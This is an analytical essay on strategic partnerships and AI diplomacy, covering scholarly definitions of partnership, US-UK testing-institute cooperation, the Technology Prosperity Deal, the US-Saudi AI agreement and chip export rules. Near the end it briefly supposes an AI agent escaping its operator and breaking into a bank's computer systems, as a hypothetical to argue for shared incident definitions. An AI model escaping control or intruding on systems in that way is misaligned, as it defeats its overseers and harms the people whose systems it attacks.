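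A statement on human control of nuclear weapons would be an obvious subject for a meeting between India and Pakistan. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would stay under human control, according to The Tribune's *Preserving strategic stability remains vital*. Experts could work out whether a Pakistani statement in the same words would mean the same thing, because the two countries store their weapons differently and have different plans for using them.

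### A thin record

The public record of Indian-Pakistani dialogue is too thin to show whether the participants discuss AI. Experts from both countries met for two days in Bangkok in October 2024. Jinnah Institute's *Track-II Dialogues* (2024) describes the meeting in a few sentences and mentions "emerging security challenges", which may or may not include AI. Kaye found that domestic politics makes participants cautious, which may be why organisers write so little.

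General claims about unofficial AI dialogue are therefore based largely on talks between Americans and Chinese, who have rich foundations to pay for meetings and think tanks eager to publish. Some lessons from those talks, such as the value of comparing definitions, probably apply elsewhere, but others may not. The United States and China build most of the leading models, so their participants can discuss how to test a model before release. The officers in Pattaya mostly represented countries that buy AI from abroad. After looking at the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, they worried about depending on foreign companies for software and satellites, a danger that the two main suppliers have little reason to discuss with each other.

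## What scholars mean by a strategic partnership

The Canadian and South Korean experts who met in Seoul were adding detail to a partnership their governments had already signed. Governments now call many of their relationships "strategic partnerships". The phrase suggests ties closer than ordinary diplomacy but short of an alliance, and scholars have argued since about 2000 over what this means.

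### A term that governments used first

China declared its first strategic partnership, with Brazil, in 1993. By the end of 2014 it had partnerships with 67 countries, according to Strüver (2016), in *International Alignment between Interests and Ideology*. China called 29 of them "comprehensive strategic", 19 "strategic" and the other 19 neither. Butcher (2024), in *Simply another practice among others?*, counts more than 100 strategic partnerships in the Asia-Pacific. Some involve joint military exercises and trade deals, while others never get beyond the announcement.

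A partnership's title may depend on one partner's domestic politics. The Obama administration had "strategic" partnerships with India, Singapore and New Zealand, but "comprehensive" ones with Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. American officials said the last three countries preferred "comprehensive", as Parameswaran (2014) reports in *Explaining US strategic partnerships in the Asia-Pacific region*. Vietnam may have avoided "strategic" because it disagreed with Washington about human rights and because Vietnamese conservatives still distrusted the United States. Vietnam has since accepted the title "comprehensive strategic partnership".

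Political scientists also inherited the term from business writing, where it describes alliances between companies. In *Strategic partnerships, international politics and IR theory*, Tyushka and Czechowska (2019) complain that the discipline has done little serious theoretical work on it. Many scholars start with the relationships that governments call partnerships and look for what they have in common. Strüver's list, for example, includes every relationship with another state that China labels a partnership. This is a practical way to start, but a definition drawn from such a list can't show that a government has misused the word.

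### The main definitions

Thomas Wilkins, who teaches international security at the University of Sydney, studied the partnership between China and Russia in 2008 and made a distinction that many later writers have adopted. States form alliances in response to a threat, but they form strategic partnerships around a general purpose, or "system principle", such as promoting a world with several centres of power. Wilkins (2011), in *‘Alignment’, not ‘alliance’*, places strategic partnerships beside alliances, coalitions and security communities as forms of "alignment". (A security community is a group of states that no longer consider war with each other possible.)

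The distinction between having a shared purpose and having a shared enemy is not entirely clear, even in the Chinese-Russian case, because a world with several centres of power is one where the United States has less power. Wilkins (2019), in *Evolving Security Alignments of the Indo-Pacific*, describes how the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which China and Russia lead, came to oppose American influence in Central Asia and refused the United States' request for observer status. Such partners may have a rival in mind without naming it or promising to fight it.

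Vidya Nadkarni's 2010 book on Asian partnerships puts more weight on flexibility. In a passage that Strüver quotes, Nadkarni calls a partnership a diplomatic instrument for "hedging against all eventualities" while the partners pursue common interests. Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam hedged in this way by becoming partners of both the United States and China. Nadkarni also says that a partnership differs from normal diplomacy because officials from many parts of the two governments meet regularly.

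Parameswaran modifies Wilkins's definition, calling a strategic partnership a loose but structured framework in which the parties address common challenges and seize opportunities in several areas. "Loose" means neither side is bound to act. When Russia and China declared their partnership in 1996, a Russian deputy foreign minister said both would "reserve the right to act freely". "Structured" means the partners agree on areas of work, name the agencies responsible and set up regular meetings. The American partnership with India, for example, had five main areas and more than 20 working groups.

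Scholars disagree about how much security matters. Wilkins originally treated it as the core of any meaningful partnership. Strüver drops this requirement because many Chinese partnerships have no distinct security component, and Chang-Liao (2023), in *The limits of strategic partnerships*, mentions only economic, political and socio-cultural issues. A partnership devoted to trade and mining would therefore count as strategic for Strüver and Chang-Liao, but perhaps not under Wilkins's original view. Strüver also thinks the process matters in itself, because states that meet regularly learn how much cooperation to expect from each other.

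Envall and Hall (2016), in *Asian Strategic Partnerships*, treat partnerships as a practice, something that officials do repeatedly and whose significance they all understand. An annual meeting of defence ministers is a practice because it recurs and both ministries know why they hold it. Envall and Hall see the spread of partnerships as a sign of new forms of "security governance", and think that scholars of Asian security have paid too much attention to the region's formal institutions.

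### Where the definitions agree

Most of these writers would accept that a strategic partnership is a declared, lasting framework for cooperation between two states across several fields, without an alliance's duty of mutual defence. Each part of this definition has exceptions. China has partnerships with the European Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which are not states. *Conceptually Defining Global Strategic Partner(ship)* distinguishes partners the EU has "formally identified" from those it has only "informally treated" as such, so a declaration may not be essential.

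The safest criterion for telling a strategic partnership from an alliance seems to be that partners have no duty to defend each other. The treaty on "comprehensive strategic partnership" that Russia and North Korea signed in June 2024 fails this test, because it requires each to help the other if it is attacked. Scholars can either give up the criterion or classify the relationship as an alliance despite its name. The second option is better, because without the criterion little separates partnerships from alliances.

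The table compares a strategic partnership with the arrangements that people most often confuse it with.

| Arrangement | Why states join | How long it lasts | What they owe each other | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance | A military threat | Often decades | Military help in stated circumstances, or at least a decision about giving it | United States and Japan |
| Coalition | A specific task | Until the task ends or members leave | Whatever they offer to contribute | The American-led force in Afghanistan |
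| Strategic partnership | Broad common purposes | Indefinitely, but leaving is easy | Regular contact and efforts to cooperate | United States and India |
| One-off agreement | A particular problem | As long as its terms require | The specific promise | The 2015 US-Chinese agreement on commercial hacking |
| Official dialogue | A wish to exchange views | As long as both keep meeting | Little beyond attendance | The 2024 talks on AI in Geneva |

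Finland and Sweden show why the difference between a partnership and an alliance matters. Both were close NATO partners for years, but NATO members had no treaty obligation to defend them, and both applied to join after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Looser ties suit a government that wants to keep its freedom, but the other partner has to plan for its exit. McNamara (2022), in *US global security partnerships in the Biden era*, points out that partnerships gave Washington prompt "exit options" once it no longer needed the cooperation.

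Dialogues are harder to separate from partnerships, because a partnership consists largely of dialogues. Butcher explains that partners often set up official, semi-official and unofficial meetings after declaring a partnership. A Track II group can therefore be part of a partnership, but its members cannot create one, since only governments can declare it. Wilkins adds that alignment partners share security objectives and exclude outsiders, while official forums such as the East Asia Summit admit a wide range of states, whose aims often conflict. By that standard, rivals who talk regularly are not aligned, however senior the participants.

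### Shared values

Friendly governments often attribute their partnerships to common values. Envall and Hall find that early partnerships rested on substantive agreement about system principles, while some later ones deepen cooperation between like-minded states and others help a state manage a partner with different values and interests. Butcher similarly concludes that shared values help the most successful partnerships last, but that a partnership can work without them if the partners' interests match.

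Strüver tested the question on China's choice of partners between 1990 and 2014, using a statistical model to estimate each country's chance of entering its first partnership with China in a given year. Countries with a socialist legal tradition were not reliably more likely to become partners, and democracies were somewhat more likely than autocracies. Countries that voted like China at the United Nations on the American-led international order were also more likely to become partners. But moving from the lowest to the highest value on either democracy or voting similarity raised the probability by only about three percentage points.

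Practical interests made more difference. The probability of a partnership rose from 1.7% for countries that produced the least oil and strategic metals to 10.9% for those that produced the most. It rose from 1.2% for countries with the smallest share of their region's military capabilities to 32.4% for those with the largest. Strüver concludes that economic interests explain partnerships better than ideology does. However, military share had the largest effect, and the effect of market size disappeared in some versions of the model. The results better fit the simpler description that China looked for important countries in each region. They also can't separate China's choices from its partners', because both governments had to agree.

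### Rivals as partners

Rivals are less likely to qualify as strategic partners under definitions that emphasise common goals. Czechowska (2013), in *The Concept of Strategic Partnership as an Input*, requires at least one shared strategic priority and no "utterly contradictory" interests that either side considers crucial. Tyushka and Czechowska (2019) described partnerships as "cooperation-while-at-competition", which seems to admit rivals more easily. China also officially expects partners to have conflicts of interest and ideology.

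Papageorgiou and Feklyunina (2025), in *Alignment as a process*, divide partnerships into "thin" and "thick". Partners in a thin partnership may do no more than consult each other on particular issues. They can disagree about which threats are urgent, regard each other as fundamentally alien, and both expect to be the dominant power. Partners in a thick partnership coordinate policies, which requires them to see each other as less alien and to have at least minimally compatible ideas of their own status. Unlike allies, they still don't have to agree on an urgent threat.

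This explains how two governments can be partners and still distrust each other. But the thin category excludes very little. Most states that hold regular talks could qualify, including some that would strongly object to being called partners.

### The label or the conduct

Czechowska separates "formal" partnerships, which exist because governments say so, from "material" ones, which exist because of how the two states behave. A material partnership in its ideal form has seven features:

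- The states treat each other as partners, for example by consulting at a high level both regularly and in crises.
- Their strategic goals converge.
- Both believe that joining forces makes those goals easier to reach.
- They cooperate over a long period, with plans that turn the declaration into specific actions.
- Their contacts are closer than those they usually have with other states.
- They have a developed network of joint bodies, exchanges and regular consultations.
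- Relations are friendly, which Czechowska judges partly by the past 100 years.

Researchers can check most of these in public records, for instance by counting presidential visits or reading national security strategies. But Czechowska's evidence for the third feature is that the two states signed a declaration of strategic partnership and use a special name for their relationship in official documents, so the test of conduct depends partly on the label. A better sign of belief would be an action that requires commitment, such as budgeting for joint projects or changing a ministry's plans after consulting the partner.

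### Two labels for the United States and China

In October 1997, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin said they would work towards a "constructive strategic partnership". They agreed to meet regularly and to set up a direct telephone link between the presidents. The statement covered several fields and did not oblige either country to defend the other, but it described the partnership as a goal. Even a scholar who relies on the labels governments use would therefore have to decide whether the two countries were partners yet.

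China and the United States did not act as partners long enough to settle whether they had a strategic partnership. China broke off contacts after the bombing of its Belgrade embassy in 1999, and George W. Bush campaigned for president calling China a "strategic competitor". Czechowska's criteria would probably have ruled out a partnership from the start because of Taiwan, which China claims and the United States arms. Under Papageorgiou and Feklyunina's looser definition, the two countries could have had a limited partnership for a year or two.

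The newer label came out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. According to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), the summit promoted a vision of "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xi used the phrase again in Shenzhen in November and called it an unprecedented undertaking. In Xinhua's account, which Global Times relayed, Trump spoke of maintaining the "stable development" of relations but did not repeat the label. The label is better evidence of how Beijing wants to describe the relationship than of a framework that both governments have adopted with the same meaning.

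The new phrase keeps "constructive" and "strategic" but drops "partnership", and "strategic" now has a different meaning. Wen Jiabao, then China's premier, explained in 2004 that a "strategic" partnership was stable, long-term and able to overcome differences of ideology. "Strategic stability" is a term from nuclear policy. In the American glossary from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, it means that neither side has a rational incentive to start using force. Two states could achieve that without cooperating on anything else, whereas partners are supposed to do things together. The 2026 label is therefore less ambitious than the 1997 one, and probably more realistic.

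The two countries now do some of what partners do. Their presidents have met three times this year, they have agreed to a dialogue on AI, and Xi has praised their joint work against drugs and telecoms fraud. But they fail Czechowska's test of preferential treatment. Fudan University describes a reported American arrangement under which about ten Chinese companies could each buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The chips would have to pass through the United States for testing, and the American government would take a share of the revenue. Washington doesn't usually impose such conditions on countries it trusts. "Thin partnership" fits the relationship fairly well, although neither government uses the term and the arrangements are too new to call lasting.

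### Is the label empty?

Critics have long suspected that many strategic partnerships have little substance. In 2000 Sean Kay distinguished those with considerable meaning from those "vague in purpose and structure". Butcher accepts that some exist in name only. They are easy to declare and give leaders something to announce at the end of a visit. Nadkarni writes of a "fiction of equality" between strong and weak partners, which is easier for the weaker government to justify to its public.

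China's response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine suggests that the label helps little in predicting how a state will act. MERICS, a German research institute on China, points out that China had partnerships with both countries and had signed the one with Ukraine in 2011. China continued its partnership with Russia and, in MERICS's words, "looks the other way". Defenders of the label can fairly reply that China broke no promise to defend Ukraine, because the partnership contained none, and that Russia's partnership had a higher title. But an official in Kyiv who relied on the word "strategic" would have expected more support from China.

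Strüver reports that higher titles generally go with broader agendas and more formal arrangements. But Strüver sorted China's partnerships by their official names and how the relationships had developed, and did not systematically compare the agreements' contents. To find out whether the titles are a useful guide, someone would have to read the agreements without knowing their titles and see whether the "comprehensive strategic" ones promised more.

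Strüver draws on a Chinese school of thought in which maintaining a relationship is valuable even before it has tangible results, because the contacts make later cooperation easier. This may be true, but this defence of partnerships can be used to excuse any number of failures, as can the similar defence of unofficial dialogues.

Researchers know much less about what partnerships change than about who signs them. Strüver said in 2016 that their benefits and drawbacks remained largely unstudied, and the later work doesn't change that. Wilkins calls Australia the most successful of Japan's new partners, but both countries are close American allies and might have worked together more even without a partnership. Misalucha-Willoughby (2018), in *How to change the game of security cooperation*, argues that diplomacy and summits between China and Southeast Asia are key forces behind regional cooperation,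 but this explains how one partnership works without a comparison to show what would have happened otherwise. Papageorgiou and Feklyunina trace the Chinese-Russian relationship through official statements from 1991 to 2024, and say they are not trying to identify causes in the usual sense.

Strüver's results also show why a simple before-and-after study would mislead. Countries that already depended heavily on trade with China were more likely to become its partners. If their trade with China then grew, the partnership might have helped, or trade might have grown anyway. A researcher could compare pairs of countries whose trade and UN votes had followed similar paths, where one became a partner and the other did not. If the partner's trade or diplomatic contacts then grew faster in most pairs, that would suggest the partnership had some effect. Some doubt would remain, since the two governments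 may have signed when they did because they already expected relations to improve.

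## AI partnerships signed by governments, compared with unofficial dialogue

American companies design most of the leading chips and many of the leading AI models, so the United States is a party to the best-documented AI partnerships. A 2024 agreement with Britain is about testing models, and a second, from September 2025, covers AI along with nuclear and quantum technology. A November 2025 agreement with Saudi Arabia is mainly about computing power.

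### The British and American testing institutes

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023 and agreed to a memorandum on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, test at least one publicly accessible model together, collaborate on research, explore staff exchanges, and share information where laws and contracts allowed. The summary uses "intend" for nearly every activity, a word drafters usually choose to avoid creating legal duties. It doesn't mention money or a new joint body.

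NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model before its release, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported in December on a similar test of OpenAI's o1. The memorandum had called only for a test of a public model. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* had said that the institutes would "work seamlessly", but "joint" was a slight exaggeration. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) notes that they ran "separate but complementary tests" on the Anthropic model. Separate tests can be useful because one team may catch what the other misses, but the teams have to know whether they are measuring the same ability.

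Their cooperation continued after Donald Trump returned to office. Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. That September, NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made their systems more secure after joint research by the two institutes. The American institute has since declined. In November 2026, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that it was on its third name, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's.

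In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the British institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior American official, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. The British had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but had not received Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic. British officials played down the effect of the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

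Washington restored access after 17 days, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was confident that testing would continue but warned that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

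The White House did not have to break the 2024 memorandum to stop the supply of models to the British institute. The two governments had arranged for their institutes to work together, but the British institute gets the models under voluntary agreements with the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Britain has no legal power to demand them, so a request to two American companies was enough.

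Britain has signed similar agreements with other friendly states. In May 2026 its institute agreed to share research and evaluation practices with Australia's, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. In October Britain and Canada renewed their May 2024 partnership and added the use of Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The Five Eyes are an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

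### The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal

The American and British governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025. The full text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, covers AI, civil nuclear power, fusion, quantum technology and, more briefly, subjects such as 6G networks. On AI, the governments intend to set up joint research programmes between named science agencies, develop models for space missions, and promote exports of chips, data centres and models. They also intend to advance the partnership between their testing institutes. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) announced that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" that partnership, but the institutes had already planned most of the listed activities in 2024, such as exchanging staff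 and measurement methods.

The memorandum creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither government to spend anything. Neither side promised to change specific laws or trade rules, according to *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave pledged a combined £31 billion, mostly for AI infrastructure in Britain, according to Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026).

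The governments planned a working group of ministers within six months of the memorandum becoming operative, and a formal review within twelve months and every year after that. The memorandum was to become operative "alongside substantive progress" on a wider trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal, so if the trade talks stalled, these periods might never begin.

In December 2025, three months after the signing, Washington suspended the deal. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote on X that Britain first had to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. The American complaints had little to do with AI research or testing. Officials were frustrated by British rules on food and industrial goods, and they objected to Britain's online safety law and its Digital Services Tax, which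 takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users.

The two governments tentatively restarted work in February 2026, beginning with nuclear power and fusion, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, citing the same Financial Times story, added that the parts on AI and quantum computing were not progressing. In late October Kirkwood still called the revival partial. Talks on the tax and online safety had stalled, and companies had abandoned some of their investment pledges.

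In September 2026 the two defence ministries announced a separate partnership on AI and autonomy, partly to protect critical infrastructure, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). The dispute over taxes and food held up the agreement that the governments had connected to trade, but it evidently did not stop all their cooperation on AI.

### The US-Saudi Strategic AI Partnership

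Prince Faisal bin Farhan, the Saudi foreign minister, and Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, signed the partnership and called it "historic" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Saudi Arabia, US Sign Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership*). Their four-paragraph *Joint Statement* (2025), dated 19 November, lists its subjects as the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI applications and infrastructure, "national capabilities" and investment. Saudi Arabia offers land, energy and a convenient location for data centres that would serve customers at home and abroad, and the United States contributes its technology.

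The statement contains no number of chips, sum of money, joint body, deadline or indication of whether the partnership is legally binding. A day earlier, the White House had announced an AI memorandum with Saudi Arabia, which may be the same document. The memorandum would give the kingdom access to American systems, with an assurance that adversaries could not use them. The White House had no further details when a reporter asked, according to Kelley in *U.S. and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement*.

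In a separate decision, the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 70,000 advanced AI chips to two companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to the House Republican Policy Committee. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) gives each country's share as 35,000. Washington had previously barred large chip exports to the Gulf states because it feared the chips would end up in China.

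By October 2026 Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, was planning another 84 megawatts of computing capacity with Nvidia, 50 of them for an unnamed American customer (The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026)). If a current chip with its cooling and networking draws two to three kilowatts, 84 megawatts would power roughly 30,000 to 40,000 chips, about as many as the US government approved for Saudi Arabia in 2025. The partnership is therefore producing business, but much of the new capacity is meant for an American customer, and Humain presumably still depends on American export licences.

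### Strategic in substance or in name

The institutes' agreement covers only one field, so it is too narrow to be a strategic partnership under the usual definition, and neither government called it one. But it meets Czechowska's tests of conduct better than the other two do. The institutes tested models together, kept working after both countries changed governments, and had a close enough relationship to lose something valuable in September 2026.

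The Technology Prosperity Deal is broad and, on paper, provides for regular meetings. It fails on duration, since the United States suspended it less than three months after it began, and its AI programme had barely started a year later. Britain and the United States are military allies with many joint bodies, so almost anything they sign looks like part of a deep partnership. The memorandum should therefore be judged only by the projects that began because of it, and there are few public signs of any on AI.

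Only the Saudi agreement has "strategic partnership", or nearly that phrase, in its title, and it has the least content. It covers only one industry, and the governments announced no institution to continue the cooperation. The wider relationship between the United States and Saudi Arabia is more substantial. The two governments signed a Strategic Defense Agreement during the same visit and an agreement on civil nuclear energy in July 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Rubio* (2026) quotes the secretary of state calling Saudi Arabia an "important strategic partner". The two countries are therefore strategic partners in substance, but the AI agreement is one commercial part of that relationship and is narrower than its title suggests.

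The Saudis don't seem to have received preferential treatment on chips either. The United Arab Emirates got the same number in 2025 under a differently named arrangement, the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership", which also includes a one-gigawatt data centre, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. In November 2026 Washington approved 300,000 chips for Qatar, although up to 200,000 of these are for American-owned data centres. By a crude count, even China, a rival, would get more chips than Saudi Arabia if the reported H200 sales went ahead in full. The number of chips Washington allows a country to buy is therefore a poor measure of how close the two governments are.

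### What each can do

The table compares partnerships like these with the unofficial dialogues that Americans, Chinese and others have held on AI.

| | Formal partnership | Unofficial dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who can commit | Ministers and agencies, though often without legal force | Nobody beyond the participants themselves |
| What they exchange | Chips, staff, research, test results and sometimes intelligence | Views, definitions, proposals and published methods |
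| Secrecy | Governments publish a text or summary and can exchange classified material | Participants can't reveal who spoke, and often publish a joint text |
| Political crisis | Either government can suspend cooperation to put pressure on the other | Meetings often continue, but officials may stop listening |
| Change of government | New leaders may drop or rename the work | The same people can keep meeting, with better or worse access to officials |
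| Disputed terms | Drafters leave them vague, or the supplier's definition applies | Participants can compare definitions and publish both |
| Suitability for rivals | Low where it involves sensitive technology | High, if both governments let people attend |

The British and American governments deliberately avoided legal duties in these agreements, which limits the importance of ministers' power to commit their governments. Officials' main advantage over participants in unofficial dialogue is that they control resources. The Commerce Department can license 35,000 chips, and the head of an institute can assign testers to a model.

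Governments can also exchange information that would be too dangerous to share in an unofficial dialogue. If British testers found that a model could break into a power station's controls, they could send the details through intelligence channels to people in Canada who have security clearances and face prosecution for leaking. Participants in an unofficial dialogue with China would have to leave the details out, because the dialogue's confidentiality protects speakers from embarrassment but doesn't make dangerous information safe to share.

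Unofficial dialogues are easier to keep going than signed partnerships, partly because less depends on them. The Brookings-Tsinghua meetings have continued since 2019 under three American presidencies, while the American president who agreed to the Technology Prosperity Deal with Britain suspended it within three months. Washington used the suspension to seek concessions on food standards because Britain wanted what the deal offered. No government could win such a concession by cancelling a meeting of professors.

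The institutes fall between government partnerships and unofficial dialogue. They are official, but they have small staffs, work on technical questions and are not linked to trade talks, which may have protected them when governments changed. They became vulnerable once their work required models that Washington considered sensitive.

Stricter US export controls could test agreements built on chip exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a push for such controls by both parties in Congress, and Democrats take over both chambers in January. If Congress tightens the rules for the Gulf, Saudi Arabia will learn whether its partnership gives it any protection. Singapore signed a declaration on secure supply chains on 15 November 2026 with the United States and eight other countries, including Britain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories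 agreed to form working groups on security and the adoption of AI, according to Mesazhi's *SHBA-ja dhe 9 vende nënshkruajnë marrëveshjen për sigurinë e zinxhirëve të furnizimit*. But the next day the US Commerce Department released a rule requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, which it considers a likely route to China. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting requirements.

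Friendly governments can usually manage with vague language, because their officials can call each other if they disagree about a phrase. Britain and the United States wrote of "secure AI innovation" and "pro-innovation" policy without defining either. Vagueness still caused a problem in 2026, because the institutes' plan to share information "across the breadth of their activities" did not settle whether British testers should see a new American model as early as American testers do. Rivals need definitions more, because each will suspect that the other has chosen a vague word to exploit it.

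Rivals could sign a partnership on a harmless subject, such as AI for weather forecasts. A partnership like the Saudi one would be much harder for the United States and China, because the United States would be supplying technology that its export controls are meant to keep from China. Unofficial dialogue suits them better because neither side has to give the other anything of military value.

### Is dialogue a first step towards partnership?

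None of the three AI agreements signed by governments is known to have started in unofficial talks. At least some of them should have if dialogue is, as people often describe it, the beginning of a process that leads to partnership.

The British and American governments announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023 and said then that they would work together. The scientists of the International Dialogues had published their first statement only days earlier, and the Forum for Cooperation on AI held its session on such institutes after the memorandum was in place. The Technology Prosperity Deal came out of a state visit and a trade negotiation. Its joint research programmes resemble something the forum had recommended, but British and American science agencies had worked together for decades and had little need for the recommendation.

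Outsiders may have had more influence on the Saudi agreement, but they were companies rather than typical Track II participants. The memorandum promotes the use of American technology abroad, a policy that Kelley says "industry heavyweights have championed". Companies that wanted to sell chips lobbied their own government, which could license the sales. They did not need unofficial talks with Saudi academics to find out whether Saudi Arabia wanted to buy.

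Government partnerships on AI could have originated in unofficial dialogue without outsiders knowing, since the meetings are confidential. But participants in such dialogue have been quick to claim credit for the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, and nobody prominent seems to have made a similar claim about these partnerships. Friendly governments also have less need for an unofficial channel at the start, since they can propose an agreement openly.

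When informal talks between friendly states matter, they seem to come after a formal agreement. Canada and South Korea signed a broad partnership before their experts met to discuss AI. Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped restore the British institute's access to models by bringing ministers and technology executives together. This suggests that informal conversation can help repair an existing partnership, although the summit was far from a Track II dialogue and Narayan had reason to be gracious to the king.

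Dialogue is more likely to come first between rivals, but what follows is usually more limited than a partnership. The Pugwash meetings preceded a treaty on missile defence, but the United States and the Soviet Union remained enemies. Chinese experts publicly suggested an incident channel months before Washington and Beijing agreed to create one, and the two countries still compete in most other areas of AI. Dialogue may help rivals reach a particular agreement, but treating partnership as the goal could even do harm, because it would give officials wary of closer ties with Beijing a reason to oppose talks about accidents.

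### Did the chip agreements need shared concepts?

The American and Saudi governments could agree to a sale of chips without agreeing on what "loss of control" means, or even on whether AI is dangerous. They needed a quantity, a price, a buyer and some confidence that the chips would stay where they were. An inspector can count chips, and both governments understand a figure such as 35,000 in the same way.

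The safeguards are difficult to word because a promise to keep American technology from adversaries leaves open who counts as an adversary and what counts as using the technology. The US government answered part of this unilaterally in its November rule. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. A Saudi data centre with 35,000 such chips would therefore reach the limit if it rented about 2% of them to Chinese companies.

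This definition of access applies to Saudi officials whether or not they accept it. They may consider a Chinese company's Riyadh subsidiary a Saudi business, but the rule is based on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters. They can object, but Washington can refuse the next licence. The partners managed without anything like the Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries because the country that supplies the chips can impose its own definitions.

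This works only for what the supplier can withhold. Suppose a Saudi company trains an AI agent on its American chips, and the agent escapes and breaks into a Texas bank's computer systems. American officials would want to hear about it within hours, from people who already knew which events to report and what details to include. The United States could grant export licences on condition that the Saudis promise to report such incidents, but a company that didn't recognise an incident wouldn't report it. The British and American institutes faced a similar problem from the start. They could not compare results without agreeing on what each test measured, so their 2024 plans began with a shared approach to evaluation. If Washington and Riyadh ever extend their partnership from supplying chips to managing how people use them, they will need to agree on what counts as an incident and what a report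 should include.
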